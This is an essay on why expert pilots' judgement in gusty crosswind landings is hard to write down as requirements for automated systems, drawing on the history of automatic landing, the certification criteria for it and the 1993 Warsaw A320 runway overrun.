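# Why expert judgement in bad conditions is hard to write down as requirements for automated systems

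## What has to be written down, and what experts cannot say

Requirements engineering is the part of system design in which engineers work out and write down what a system has to achieve. It is hardest when the system will take over a task from skilled people who rely on judgement, particularly in rare or violent conditions. The standard example is landing an aeroplane in a gusting crosswind (the part of the wind that blows across the runway). Airline pilots make such landings routinely and rarely have accidents, yet few could fully explain to an engineer how they do it.

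A pilot can work without an explicit account of their judgement, and examiners license pilots largely by watching them fly. But the designers of an automatic controller need explicit statements to build it, and certifiers, the officials who decide whether an aircraft may enter service, need them to check it. Skill that nobody can put into words is one of several possible reasons these statements are hard to write, though people often treat it as the only one. The different causes call for different remedies.

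### A landing, step by step

A medium-sized airliner is approaching a runway at 140 knots, with a 25-knot wind blowing straight across it. The pilot follows a path that slopes down at about three degrees and holds a target speed that includes a few extra knots to allow for gusts. If the nose pointed along the runway, the wind would carry the aircraft off to one side, so the pilot points the nose into the wind by just enough to cancel the drift. The sine of the required angle is 25 divided by 140, which puts the nose about 10 degrees off the runway. In a gust of 35 knots, the correct angle would be a little over 14 degrees. But a gust may last only a few seconds and a heavy aircraft responds slowly, so experienced pilots correct for some gusts and not others, because a pilot who corrected for every gust would soon be weaving.

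At this speed and slope, the aircraft sinks at about 12 feet per second. United States certification rules require designers to size the landing gear for 10 feet per second at the design landing weight, and passengers would complain about much slower impacts. The pilot therefore raises the nose about 20 to 30 feet above the runway to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. Without it, the wheels would hit the ground about two seconds later.

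In the same few seconds the pilot has to straighten the aircraft, because the nose still points 10 degrees away from the direction of travel. Pressing a rudder pedal swings the nose into line with the runway. The swing makes the windward wing move faster and lift, so the pilot holds it down with the ailerons, the hinged panels that control roll. The slight bank also resists the drift. Straightening too early gives the wind time to push the aircraft towards the runway edge, while straightening too late means landing with the wheels at an angle to the direction of travel. A gust or lull at this point changes the right moment to straighten, and the pilot has no time to work out by how much.

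After touchdown the crew use spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift and put weight on the wheels), reverse thrust and brakes. The crosswind still pushes on the tail fin and tends to turn the nose into the wind, while the rudder becomes less effective as the aircraft slows. On a wet runway the tyres have less grip to hold the aircraft straight.

The pilot can go around (abandon the landing and climb away to try again or divert) at any stage of the approach, and even just after touchdown. Manufacturers' procedures generally rule this out once the crew have selected reverse thrust. Airlines set limits and criteria for the choice, and the pilot decides within them.

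Much of a crosswind landing is easy to write down. The path, the speed, the angle of the nose and the approximate height of the flare can be given as numbers or worked out from them. It is harder to specify how much of a gust to correct for, exactly when to straighten the aircraft, and when to abandon an untidy approach. An instructor can tell a student to flare when the runway looks right, and the student will learn what that means over many landings, but an engineer cannot build a system from that instruction.

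### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

To say what an engineer could build from, it helps to have the vocabulary of Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two software researchers who separated kinds of statement that project documents tend to mix. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, define a requirement by reference to the world outside the machine: it states what must be true there when the system is in use. A specification states what the machine must do, in terms of the signals it can sense and control. Connecting the two are claims about the world that hold whatever the machine does. Jackson and Zave called these environment properties in 1995, and domain assumption is the name that later became common. The job is complete when the requirement follows from the other two:

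specification + domain assumptions ⟹ requirement

The worked example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo's main requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The control software receives a signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It receives no signal when somebody enters, and it cannot make anybody pay. So the engineers have to use facts about the turnstile to turn the requirement about entries into one about pushes and locks. Every entry follows a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping leaves at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry, and another 10 before the next visitor can push. The software therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after the last push that somebody has paid for. If the damping wore out and visitors could follow each other more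 quickly, the software could let people in free while still meeting its specification.

Jackson and Zave give three tests that a requirement must pass before it can serve as a specification. It may mention only things that the machine shares with the world through its signals, it may constrain only things that the machine controls directly, and it may depend only on what has already happened. A landing requirement might be that the aircraft touches down in the marked zone, pointing along the runway and gently enough for the landing gear, and stops before the runway ends. This requirement fails all three tests. No instrument on an ordinary airliner measures the gust that will arrive in two seconds. The controller moves the rudder, elevators and throttles, but it does not directly control the aircraft's position or the wind. The touchdown is also still in the future when the controller has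 to act. Domain assumptions have to fill these gaps, including assumptions about how the aircraft responds to its controls, how quickly gusts build and how well tyres grip a wet surface.

Engineers similarly distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is right for the real task. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, an office door may open only to a valid password, as specified, but still admit a stranger who uses a password that an employee lent him. The specification relied on a false domain assumption, that staff keep their passwords to themselves. This example is adapted from *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter (Easterbrook, 2004).

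Easterbrook draws the boundary slightly differently. He counts the further check that specification and assumptions together imply the requirement as verification, since it becomes a matter of logic once everything is written precisely enough. He also notes that many authors, and a standard from the engineering body IEEE, do not separate requirements from specifications. Either way, somebody still has to judge whether the assumptions are true and whether the list of requirements is complete. Easterbrook regards that judgement as always subjective, because two competent people can disagree about what the world is like. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, likewise finds that validation depends heavily on domain knowledge. For a crosswind landing, pilots hold much of that knowledge.

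### Knowledge that people use and cannot state

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in acting but cannot fully state. The best-known expression of the idea is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "We can know more than we can tell". His example was driving, a skill that studying the theory of the motor car cannot replace. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used the remark to explain which kinds of work computers had taken over. A programmer has to know the steps of a task before writing them into a program, so computers did best at work that follows explicit procedures and progressed more slowly at work that people could do but not explain.

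Machine learning lets engineers train a system on examples without first writing the rules, but it has helped less with checking the system. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) uses medical diagnosis as an example. Doctors had never codified their expertise in reading scans, so it is hard to list the characteristics that an automated reader ought to have. A developer may therefore have a working system but no full statement of what counts as correct.

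In a 1980 report for the United States Air Force, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, proposed an explanation of how people come to know things they cannot put into words. In a later revision, a learner passes through five stages. A novice follows rules that ignore context, such as changing gear at a given speed. An advanced beginner starts to use cues that nobody has defined exactly, such as the sound of the engine. A competent performer chooses a plan and feels responsible for it. A proficient performer sees at once what kind of situation this is but still deliberates over what to do. An expert usually sees and acts without deliberating.

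On this account, an engineer who asks an expert for rules will tend to get the ones the expert learned as a beginner and no longer uses. This is a useful warning for anyone who collects requirements by interview. But the scheme rests mainly on reflection and examples, and it understates how much of their reasoning experts can put into words. An airline crew approaching a wet runway still calculates the landing distance and talks through what would make them go around.

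Gary Klein, a psychologist, interviewed people who make decisions under pressure, including fire commanders, and found that they seldom compared options. A commander would recognise a situation as a familiar type and so have an idea of what to expect, which cues to watch and what to do. The commander then imagined taking that action, went ahead if it seemed to work, and changed it or tried another if it did not. Klein called this the recognition-primed decision model. In one of his cases, a lieutenant ordered his crew out of a burning house moments before the floor gave way, and credited a sixth sense. Careful questioning revealed that he had responded to ordinary cues. The fire had not reacted to water as a kitchen fire should, and the room was too hot and too quiet, because the main fire was in the basement below.

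The lieutenant's knowledge was tacit when he acted on it, but an interviewer later recovered a good part of it. Only evidence can show how much experts leave out in such interviews. Klein's model fits a pilot's choice to go around rather well, since the pilot may recognise that an approach is going wrong before any single number is out of limits. It fits straightening the aircraft less well, because that skill lies partly in continuous small movements of the hands and feet, and questioning pilots about them may produce little that an engineer could use.

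### When intuition deserves trust

Klein's commanders were good at their work, but other research, associated above all with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, had found professionals whose confident intuitions were poor. Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they concluded that the quality of an intuition depends on two conditions. The first is a regular environment, where cues that a person could in principle identify have a stable relation to what happens next. The second is an adequate chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

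A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker, for example, involves a lot of chance, but players can learn to play in ways that reliably improve their odds. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is no guide to accuracy, because people without skill can feel just as sure as those with it. An expert's conviction that an approach "felt fine" is therefore weak evidence by itself.

An ordinary crosswind landing easily meets both conditions. The aircraft obeys the same physics each time, the pilot feels the result within seconds, and a short-haul pilot may make a couple of hundred landings a year. But in severe weather near the limit of what the aircraft can handle, with heavy rain and gusts coming over nearby buildings, the cues in the cockpit may be only loosely related to the wind over the runway. The tower's wind report is an average over some minutes, taken from an instrument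 that may be well away from the touchdown point. A pilot's intuition could still be reliable if the wind were merely gusty, just as a poker player's can be despite chance, but not if the relation between cues and outcomes kept changing.

Many pilots also meet such conditions only a few times in a career, and the outcome of each landing gives them only rough feedback. A pilot who continues a poor approach and lands without damage learns that continuing worked, but not how small the margin was. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings that teach people the wrong lesson "wicked". Simulators offer more practice, but the lessons are only as good as the simulator's model of wind. If engineers had a fully trustworthy model of severe gusts, they would also have solved much of the problem of designing the automated controller.

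Some of what experts cannot put into words may therefore not be reliable knowledge. If an engineer asks ten captains about landing in extreme gusts and gets ten vague answers, the captains may have deep skill that words cannot capture, or they may equally have strong impressions, few cases and a run of good luck. This is an inference from the two conditions, which Kahneman and Klein did not test on crosswind landings. One objection is that severe gusts differ from moderate ones partly in degree, so a pilot with thousands of landings may carry a good deal of skill over. Even so, the possibility means that "as good as an experienced pilot" is a sensible target for a designer only where pilots have been shown to be reliable.

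### Rules that mention the pilot's skill

Aviation regulators long ago found a practical way round this difficulty by referring to the pilot's skill in the rule itself. Under Section 25.125 of the United States Federal Aviation Regulations, which covers landing distances for large transport aeroplanes, the landings may not require "exceptional piloting skill or alertness". Test pilots fly the aircraft and judge whether it passes. The requirement stops a manufacturer from claiming a short landing distance that only its best test pilot could achieve.

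The reference to "exceptional" skill in section 25.125 does not carry over to a machine. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, reviewed work on formal specification, which states required behaviour in mathematical logic so that software can help to check it. They report that requirements which refer to pilots of a certain level of skill are "not presently amenable to formalisation". They say this in two sentences, without an argument or a sample rule, so it is the judgement of informed researchers and not a tested result. The difficulty with section 25.125 is that "exceptional" compares one pilot with pilots in general. No signal on board corresponds to that comparison, and without a pilot the word has nothing to refer to.

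Other rules for pilots are easier to write down formally. Sogokon and colleagues describe a study in which Matt Webster and co-workers took three rules from the British Rules of the Air, which run to roughly 15,000 words. They expressed the three in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. One requires two aircraft approaching head-on to each turn right if there is danger of collision. A program then checked a model of an unmanned aircraft's control system against the rules. Somebody still has to decide what counts as danger of collision. The result also depends on whether the logical version keeps the meaning of the original and whether the model behaves like the real aircraft, which the program cannot check.

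Measuring how well a task comes out can partly substitute for describing the skill it takes. ADS-33, a United States Army standard for helicopter handling, does this for hovering. To meet its "desired" level, the pilot must hold the aircraft within 3 feet of a point on the ground, and within 5 degrees of a heading, for 30 seconds. Engineers have scaled down tests from the same standard for small drones, replacing the pilot's part in the assessment with a score for how closely and how briskly the drone follows its path. But the hover standard also requires that there be no "objectionable oscillations", and a person has to judge which oscillations are objectionable. The numbers also came from people, who judged that 3 feet was close enough. For a landing in gusts, people would have to make that sort of judgement about the weather as well as the aircraft.

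### Four possible sources of difficulty

When a project fails to write down what a good pilot does, there are at least four places to look for the cause.

The familiar obstacle is skill that experts cannot put into words. For example, a pilot straightens the aircraft at the right moment but cannot say how they time it. If this is the real obstacle, better interviews should help, and so should recordings of pilots at work that a machine can learn from.

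Some rules are simple to state but depend on conditions that the instruments on board cannot measure. One such rule is "Do not land if the runway is too slippery to stop on", because the crew have no direct reading of the grip until the wheels are down. Engineers then use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the condition that matters. The proxy can be wrong, as in a 1993 accident at Warsaw, when wheel rotation did not correctly indicate whether the aircraft was on the ground. A better sensor might solve this problem, but more talk with pilots would not.

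An unmodelled environment is a separate problem. Even if an aircraft can measure the wind at every instant, its designers may be unable to predict what the wind will do next. Without some description of the gusts a controller may meet, nobody can show that it will cope with them. Abeywickrama and colleagues raise this problem for drones that deliver parcels in cities, where the wind can change sharply over a short distance, and ask how to specify what a drone should do in situations beyond the limits of its training. One response is to forbid flight outside a stated range of weather, which reduces the problem but makes the system less useful.

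The last category is undecided trade-offs. Going around uses fuel and time and may lead to a second attempt in the same wind, while continuing the landing risks a damaged aircraft or worse. Pilots decide on each flight how much of one risk to accept to avoid the other, and two good pilots may decide differently on the same evening. Weather data can't settle this choice, and it need not depend on skills that pilots can't explain. A designer has to choose in advance for every flight the system will fly, and an airline or regulator has to be willing to take responsibility for the level of risk chosen.

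## Automatic landing in fog, which was successfully specified

Until the 1960s, an airline pilot normally had to see the runway to land on it. Radio beams guided the aircraft down to about 200 feet, and from there the pilot found the runway lights, judged the height by eye and raised the nose to slow the descent before touchdown. If the fog was too thick for that, the flight had to wait or divert, and winter fog could close London Heathrow for days at a time. Autoland, a system that flies the aircraft to touchdown automatically, removed the need to see the runway. Engineers specified what the system had to do, and regulators found a way to check it, without anyone first explaining how pilots judge a landing.

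### From wartime airfields to passenger flights

British bombers returning from raids in the Second World War sometimes found all their home airfields covered in fog, and crews died because of it. In 1945 and 1946 the British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) to work on the problem for military and civil aircraft. Another British team had already landed an aircraft automatically in complete darkness early in 1945, using an American radio beam. That aircraft approached slowly enough, and at a shallow enough angle, to fly straight onto the ground without a flare, but a fast, heavy airliner would have to flare before touching down.

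BLEU's researchers decided within a few years that the whole landing should be automatic, but they could not yet measure the aircraft's height or its alignment with the runway accurately enough. The Instrument Landing System (ILS), which airports were then adopting, transmits one radio beam along the runway centreline, called the localiser, and another along the descent path, called the glide path. In the 1940s neither beam was accurate enough below about 200 feet. To keep the aircraft on the centreline, BLEU laid a mile-long cable on each side of the runway and fitted the aircraft with a detector for the cables' signals. To measure height, it developed a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground and could distinguish differences of 2 feet near the surface.

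BLEU demonstrated the complete system in 1950 and had made more than 2,000 automatic landings by October 1958. According to test notes from that year, a Canberra jet landing in a strong tailwind in March floated too far along the runway. The engineers adjusted the system over another 20 flights, and in June it put the aircraft down on its main wheels and straightened it correctly. Most airports had no room for the cables, but better ILS antennas eventually made them unnecessary.

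American officials at first preferred to give pilots better instruments and leave them in control, but changed their minds after sending an airliner to Britain in 1961 to have BLEU's system fitted and tested. British European Airways, which had suffered several accidents in poor visibility, had meanwhile learned that pilots easily misread a few lights glimpsed through fog, especially while also flying on instruments. Thick fog therefore largely removed the stable relation between cues and outcomes that is Kahneman and Klein's first condition for trustworthy intuition, and left even pilots who were experts at landing with little reliable judgement for engineers to capture.

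In June 1965 one of the airline's Tridents made the first automatic touchdown with passengers on board, on a flight from Paris to Heathrow. A crew a few feet above a runway they cannot see may be unable to take over if autoland fails, so the Trident had three autopilot channels. If one disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it. British officials and engineers had also agreed on a safety target of no more than one accident in ten million landings, which let them work out how reliable each part had to be. By 1980 the Trident fleet had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service.

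### How the aircraft flares by itself

During the approach, the autopilot measures how far the aircraft has strayed from the two ILS beams and steers to reduce the error. Following the glide path to the runway would land the aircraft at its full rate of descent, so in the last few seconds the autopilot uses the radio altimeter instead.

The basic flare law makes the rate of descent proportional to height:

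dh/dt = −h/τ

Here h is the height of the wheels above the runway and τ is a constant, measured in seconds. The aircraft descends quickly while it is high and more slowly as it nears the ground. Followed exactly, this law would never bring the wheels down, because the rate of descent would shrink to nothing along with the height. Designers can solve this by adding a small constant rate, v:

dh/dt = −(h/τ + v)

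Suppose τ is 4 seconds and v is 2 feet per second. At 40 feet, the law gives a descent rate of 40/4 + 2 = 12 feet per second. This matches the descent rate in the earlier 140-knot example, so the flare begins without a jolt. After two seconds the aircraft is at 21 feet and descending at about 7 feet per second, and after four it is just under 10 feet up and descending at 4.4 feet per second. It touches down after 7.2 seconds at 2 feet per second, having travelled about 1,700 feet along the runway since the flare began. A 10-knot tailwind would carry it roughly 120 feet further in the same time.

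These values are illustrative, and manufacturers tune the flare law for each type of aircraft. In this example, the flare starts higher than a pilot would typically begin it. The autopilot compares the commanded rate of descent with the actual rate and moves the elevators to correct any difference. Separate functions reduce the thrust and align the nose with the runway. The flare law needs only a height and a rate of descent, both of which the aircraft can measure, so an engineer can write it without knowing what a pilot means by saying that the runway looks right.

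The law relies on a domain assumption about the ground. A radio altimeter measures the height above whatever is directly below, which is only a proxy for height above the runway, and a poor one at some airports. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks manufacturers to consider a runway on a hilltop, where the ground before it climbs at a slope of 12.5%. At 140 knots, the ground beneath the aircraft would rise by about 30 feet every second, so the measured height would shrink at 42 feet per second while the aircraft descended at only 12. Another profile has a sea wall, where the ground steps up by 20 feet just before the runway. If such terrain disrupts the system, the manufacturer has to state a limit in the flight manual.

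The requirements for automatic landing also rest on assumptions about the runway's radio beams. In its first criteria for automatic landing, the FAA (1968), the United States aviation regulator, had manufacturers assume that the localiser beam would stay within set tolerances about 95% of the time. An aircraft or vehicle in the wrong place can reflect the beam and bend it. In poor visibility, controllers therefore keep traffic out of a protected area around the antennas and leave more space between arrivals, so a busy airport handles fewer flights. *How aircraft land when pilots can't see the runway*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, treats airport equipment such as antennas and lighting as part of the landing system.

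### What counts as a good enough landing

EASA's current criteria for automatic landing are in CS-AWO, its certification specifications for all-weather operations (Issue 2, 2022). They define an acceptable landing mainly by where and how the aircraft touches down, and give an acceptable probability of breaching each limit.

| Event | Average probability | Probability with one condition at its worst |
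|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m (200 ft) from the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1 million beyond 823 m (2,700 ft) | 1 in 100,000 beyond 914 m (3,000 ft) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m (70 ft) from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Landing loads above the structural limit | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
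| Bank so steep that a wing tip, engine or propeller touches before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

For the average, engineers let all the conditions, including the aircraft's weight, the wind and the accuracy of the beams, vary as they would in service. For the last column, they fix one condition at its worst value and let the others vary. If that condition is the wind, EASA bases the acceptable probability on how often such winds are reported.

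Manufacturers can check the structural limit using two separate quantities. The rate of descent at touchdown must not exceed 10 feet per second, or the rate used to certify the structure if that is higher, and the sideways load must stay within its own limit. The flare in the example ends at 2 feet per second, well below the limit on descent rate.

The average figures in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* are the same. This circular is guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply. It also includes a target that at least 95% of test approaches that get below 500 feet should end in a successful landing, and the system may abandon the rest.

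An engineer can check all these limits from recordings, without considering how the aircraft stayed within them. EASA still uses human performance as a benchmark, requiring automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. Manufacturers may not weaken this requirement on the grounds that crews use autoland on only a small share of flights. A system ten times as dangerous as manual landing would fail even if crews used it for only one landing in a hundred, so that it added little to an airline's total risk.

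### Why test flights cannot prove the numbers

Suppose each landing independently has a probability p of going outside the limits. The chance of making N landings without a failure is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a run with no failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−Np) equal to 0.05 gives Np ≈ 3, so:

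upper bound on p ≈ 3/N

A manufacturer would need about three million landings without a failure to show by counting alone that failures are rarer than one in a million. A test aircraft making 20 landings every day would take more than 400 years to complete them. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million. Testing the bank limit, which is set at one in ten million, would take 30 million landings. Even if every one of the Trident's first 50,000 automatic landings in service had stayed within today's limits, they would have shown only that failures were rarer than about one in 17,000.

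Manufacturers therefore have to rely on simulation. A computer simulates the same landing repeatedly, each time drawing the weight, balance, wind and beam errors at random from their expected distributions. It can run far faster than real time, so engineers can simulate as many landings as they need. EASA then requires flight tests to check the simulation, and says that manufacturers have typically used programmes of about 100 landings. By the formula above, 100 landings without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Manufacturers use these landings mainly to show that the simulated aircraft behaves like the real one, by comparing recordings of the two and the scatter of their touchdown points.

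This method works less well when a person is flying, because a pilot cannot fly a simulator faster than real time. Some aircraft have a head-up display, which projects guidance onto a transparent screen so the pilot can land by hand in fog. The FAA applies the same touchdown limits to these systems. It samples the pilots' skill rather than trying to describe it, and typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, flown by pilots of varied experience. Even 1,000 landings without a failure would only support a failure rate of no more than 3 in 1,000, so engineers have to extrapolate from how widely the touchdowns scatter.

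### The wind inside the computer

A simulation of three million landings is useful only if it contains the right weather. EASA and the FAA publish wind models that manufacturers may use. A typical simulation first picks a steady wind for the whole approach, using statistics on how often aircraft land in winds of each strength and direction. It then makes the wind vary with height. Finally, it adds turbulence by filtering random noise so that the gusts have realistic strength and duration.

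The steady winds typically reach at least 25 knots from ahead, 15 from the side and 10 from behind. American criteria from the early 1970s already used these three figures, along with moderate turbulence and a wind that changed by 8 knots per 100 feet over the last 200 feet of the descent.

Whether an automatic landing system passes can depend heavily on how much the wind scatters its touchdowns. An example in the FAA's circular concerns errors in satellite guidance, but its figures can also illustrate the effect of wind. The hypothetical aircraft touches down on average 1,500 feet from the start of the runway, and the distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 220 feet. The far limit of 2,700 feet is almost 5.5 standard deviations beyond the average, so the aircraft would land beyond it about once in 40 million landings. If a rougher wind model increased the standard deviation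 by a quarter, to 275 feet, the aircraft would land beyond the limit about six times in every million landings. That is more than 250 times as often, which would be enough to fail a system that had passed comfortably.

A hundred test landings in the right winds would reveal a change of that size in the scatter, but almost nothing about whether the bell curve still holds five standard deviations from the average, where the rare failures lie. If real gusts produce more extreme touchdowns than the filtered random noise used to simulate them, running more simulations will repeat the error. A model that holds the steady wind constant will also miss a sudden change in wind direction during an approach, and one built from general statistics will not include the disturbed air behind a particular hangar.

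Strong winds are also hard to test in, because the manufacturer has to wait for them. EASA wants flight tests to reach the full steady wind used in the simulation. If they do not, it may accept at least four landings in 80% of that wind or more (at least 12 knots for a 15-knot crosswind), provided that they show enough margin and match the simulation. EASA also allows three ways to measure the wind in a test, so the same landing could count as a test of three different wind speeds. Manufacturers can use the mean reported by air traffic control plus half the gust, an average recorded for 20 seconds around touchdown, or a calculated mean plus the largest recorded gust.

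### Why the pilot keeps the gusty days

Airbus limits automatic landings in its A320 to a crosswind of 20 knots, but its test pilots have landed the same type by hand in 33 knots, gusting to 38. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the second is a demonstrated value, which the FAA treats as information and not as a limit. Still, the gap is large, and there are many landings that an airline may assign to a pilot but not to the autopilot. The autoland limit for Boeing's 747-400 is higher, at 25 knots.

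Fog happens to suit automatic landing. It hides the runway from the pilot but has little effect on the radio beams or the altimeter. The fog that used to close Heathrow also forms in nearly still air, and a fresh wind tends to clear it. Airlines therefore lose little by ruling out automatic landings in strong winds, since on most windy days pilots can see well enough to land by hand. Sea fog and blowing snow are exceptions, because they can occur with strong wind. If the wind is above the autoland limit and the crew cannot see enough to land by hand, they have to wait or divert.

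In gusts, unlike in fog, the pilot has the advantage. The pilot can see the runway, while the autopilot usually detects a gust only after it has started to move the aircraft. Designers could make the autopilot react more sharply, but it would then also follow small bends in the radio beam, which it cannot easily distinguish from real movements of the aircraft. They therefore limit how quickly it responds, which makes it worse at handling rapid changes in the wind.

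A machine can land in a crosswind, as BLEU's Canberra did in March 1958 when it flew an automatic approach and landing in a strong one. But landing successfully a few times is much easier than showing that failures are rarer than one in a million, and the evidence gets weaker as the wind gets stronger. Manufacturers also have little commercial reason to pay for better evidence while pilots can land by hand on the same days.

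In CS-AWO, EASA lets a manufacturer state higher wind limits than its analysis supports if the crew will be able to see the runway from at least 200 feet. The crew's supervision makes up for the missing evidence, so the manufacturer has to show that the crew can rely on the view outside to detect "unsatisfactory performance". The provision does not define that phrase, so it is still partly up to the pilot to judge when an automatic landing has gone wrong, even though engineers specified the flare itself without that kind of judgement.

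### Was the pilot's skill ever described?

One could argue that the engineers changed the task until it no longer required the pilot's skill, rather than automating that skill. They added transmitters to the runway, controllers kept traffic away from the beams, and manufacturers excluded the most difficult winds. The history largely supports this. The engineers replaced the pilot's view with measurements of position and height, then adjusted the system by flying it.

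However, the criteria do draw on how pilots fly. If a system straightens the aircraft before touchdown, the FAA says it should do so in a way consistent with a pilot's manual technique, which typically means lowering the windward wing and slipping sideways into the wind. It applies a similar standard to lowering the nose after landing. EASA rules out unusual control movements that might lead a pilot to take over, except after a failure or in extreme conditions. But these provisions describe only the general form of the manoeuvre, which flying manuals explain. They do not specify when to straighten the aircraft in a gust or how much of the gust to correct for.

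In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement stayed much the same, since the aircraft still had to touch down gently in the right part of the runway. The engineers changed the domain assumptions, partly by building equipment that made them true and partly by forbidding automatic landings where they might be false. An airliner that depends on ILS therefore cannot land automatically at an airport without it. Using a camera to find the runway would remove that dependence, but engineers would then need to specify what a runway looks like.

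To raise the A320's autoland limit from 20 knots to 33, Airbus would need a reliable model of gusts at that strength, more test landings in those winds, and probably a controller that responded faster. Interviews with pilots might suggest how to design the controller, but they would not show how often it would miss the runway.

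## Two accidents over what counts as being on the ground

Even when a pilot lands by hand, parts of the landing are automatic. An airliner's computers control when the spoilers may open and when the engines may reverse their thrust. On the Airbus A320, they also reduce the movement of the ailerons once the aircraft is down. All of this depends on whether the aircraft is on the ground. No instrument measures that directly, although it sounds much easier to specify than the right moment to straighten up in a gust. The A320's designers therefore had to write rules about signals that usually go with being on the ground. Those signals were misleading in two landings in strong wind, at Warsaw in 1993 and Hamburg in 2008.

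### How the A320 detected a landing

An A320 has two main landing gear legs, one on each side. Each contains a shock absorber that shortens under the aircraft's weight, and a switch that detects the shortening. On the A320 of 1993, the leg had to carry at least 6.3 tonnes to trigger the switch. Other sensors measured how fast the wheels were turning. The designers used these signals in the conditions for all three braking devices.

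| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, or the wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes (normal mode) | The wheels on both main legs turning at more than 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer |

The crew also had to select the spoilers and reversers, but doing so had no effect until the conditions were met. The crew could not override these conditions, even in an emergency.

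Designers lock these devices because they are dangerous in the air. In May 1991 a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. An aircraft that opened its spoilers fully just above the runway would lose lift and drop. Faults can also open spoilers. *FCTL check after EFCS reset on ground* (Tritschler, 2008) reports one that extended in flight on an A320 without being commanded. The condition on the wheel brakes instead lets the wheels spin up before the brakes grip, because a locked wheel can burst its tyre.

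### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904 left Frankfurt for Warsaw with 64 passengers and six crew. The captain flying it had recently returned from illness and was being checked by a training captain in the right-hand seat. As they approached, a weather front was crossing the airport with heavy rain. An aircraft that had just landed reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. If a headwind drops, an aircraft loses airspeed and lift, so pilots who expect wind shear fly faster to keep a reserve. The normal approach speed for the aircraft's weight was about 130 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots more, and the crew flew at 145 to 150.

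The tower told the crew the wind was 13 knots, mostly from ahead. This report was out of date because the front was turning the wind round behind them. They had a tailwind of about 25 knots between 300 and 200 feet, and it was still over 15 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10. A cockpit display showed the tailwind, and the crew talked about the changing wind, but they continued.

At 50 feet, the aircraft had an airspeed of 159 knots and a ground speed of 172 knots. The pilot expected a crosswind from the right and had lowered the right wing to counter it, so the right wheels touched down first.

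| Time after first contact | Distance along the runway | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 770 m | Right main leg compressed, at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 3 seconds | 1,028 m | Nose wheel down |
| 4 seconds | 1,113 m | Crew selected full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 9 seconds | 1,525 m | Left main leg compressed, at 154 knots |
| 11 seconds | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully open |
| About 13 seconds | About 1,830 m | Wheel brakes began to work |
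| 14 seconds | 1,900 m | Reverse thrust at full power |
| 31 seconds | 2,800 m | Aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots |

The pilot had tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact and, when they did nothing, asked the training captain to help. Ninety metres beyond the runway, the aircraft hit an earth bank that carried the airport's localiser antenna. The impact killed the training captain. A passenger who had lost consciousness died in the smoke, and everyone else escaped before fire destroyed the cabin.

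### The assumption that failed

The designers had two requirements to meet. The spoilers and reversers must never deploy in flight, and they must deploy promptly once the aircraft is on the runway and the crew want to stop. The computer cannot sense "on the runway", so the specification mentions compressed shock absorbers and turning wheels instead. In Jackson and Zave's terms, connecting the two takes a pair of domain assumptions, which for the spoilers are:

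both legs compressed, or both sets of wheels turning ⟹ the aircraft is on the runway

the aircraft is on the runway ⟹ both legs will compress, or both sets of wheels will turn, almost at once

The first assumption, which prevents deployment in flight, held at Warsaw, but the second failed for nine seconds. The computers met their specification throughout, so verification would have found nothing wrong with them.

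Clive Leyman, who had been responsible for the A320's landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, worked out why the legs did not compress. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), he estimated that at 152 knots the wings were still holding up 51.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed just under 59. The 7.3 tonnes resting on the runway could compress one leg, which needed 6.3 tonnes, but not both, which needed 12.6. Even with its wings level, the aircraft would have had to slow to about 143 knots before both legs compressed, which Leyman estimated would take about four seconds. With the weight mainly on the right leg, it took nine seconds.

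The designers had allowed for wheel speed as an alternative signal, but that failed too. The tyres were aquaplaning on about 3 millimetres of water, riding on it without gripping the runway, so they did not spin up properly. The left wheels were in the air or barely touching. High speed undermined both signals, even though they seemed independent, because it kept weight off the legs and made aquaplaning more likely.

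The crew landed fast because of the wind-shear warning, and on one wheel because of their crosswind training. Both were known practices, and an engineer who asked a few pilots how they land in a crosswind would soon have heard about the lowered wing. The combination of a lowered wing with so much speed and water would have been harder to foresee.

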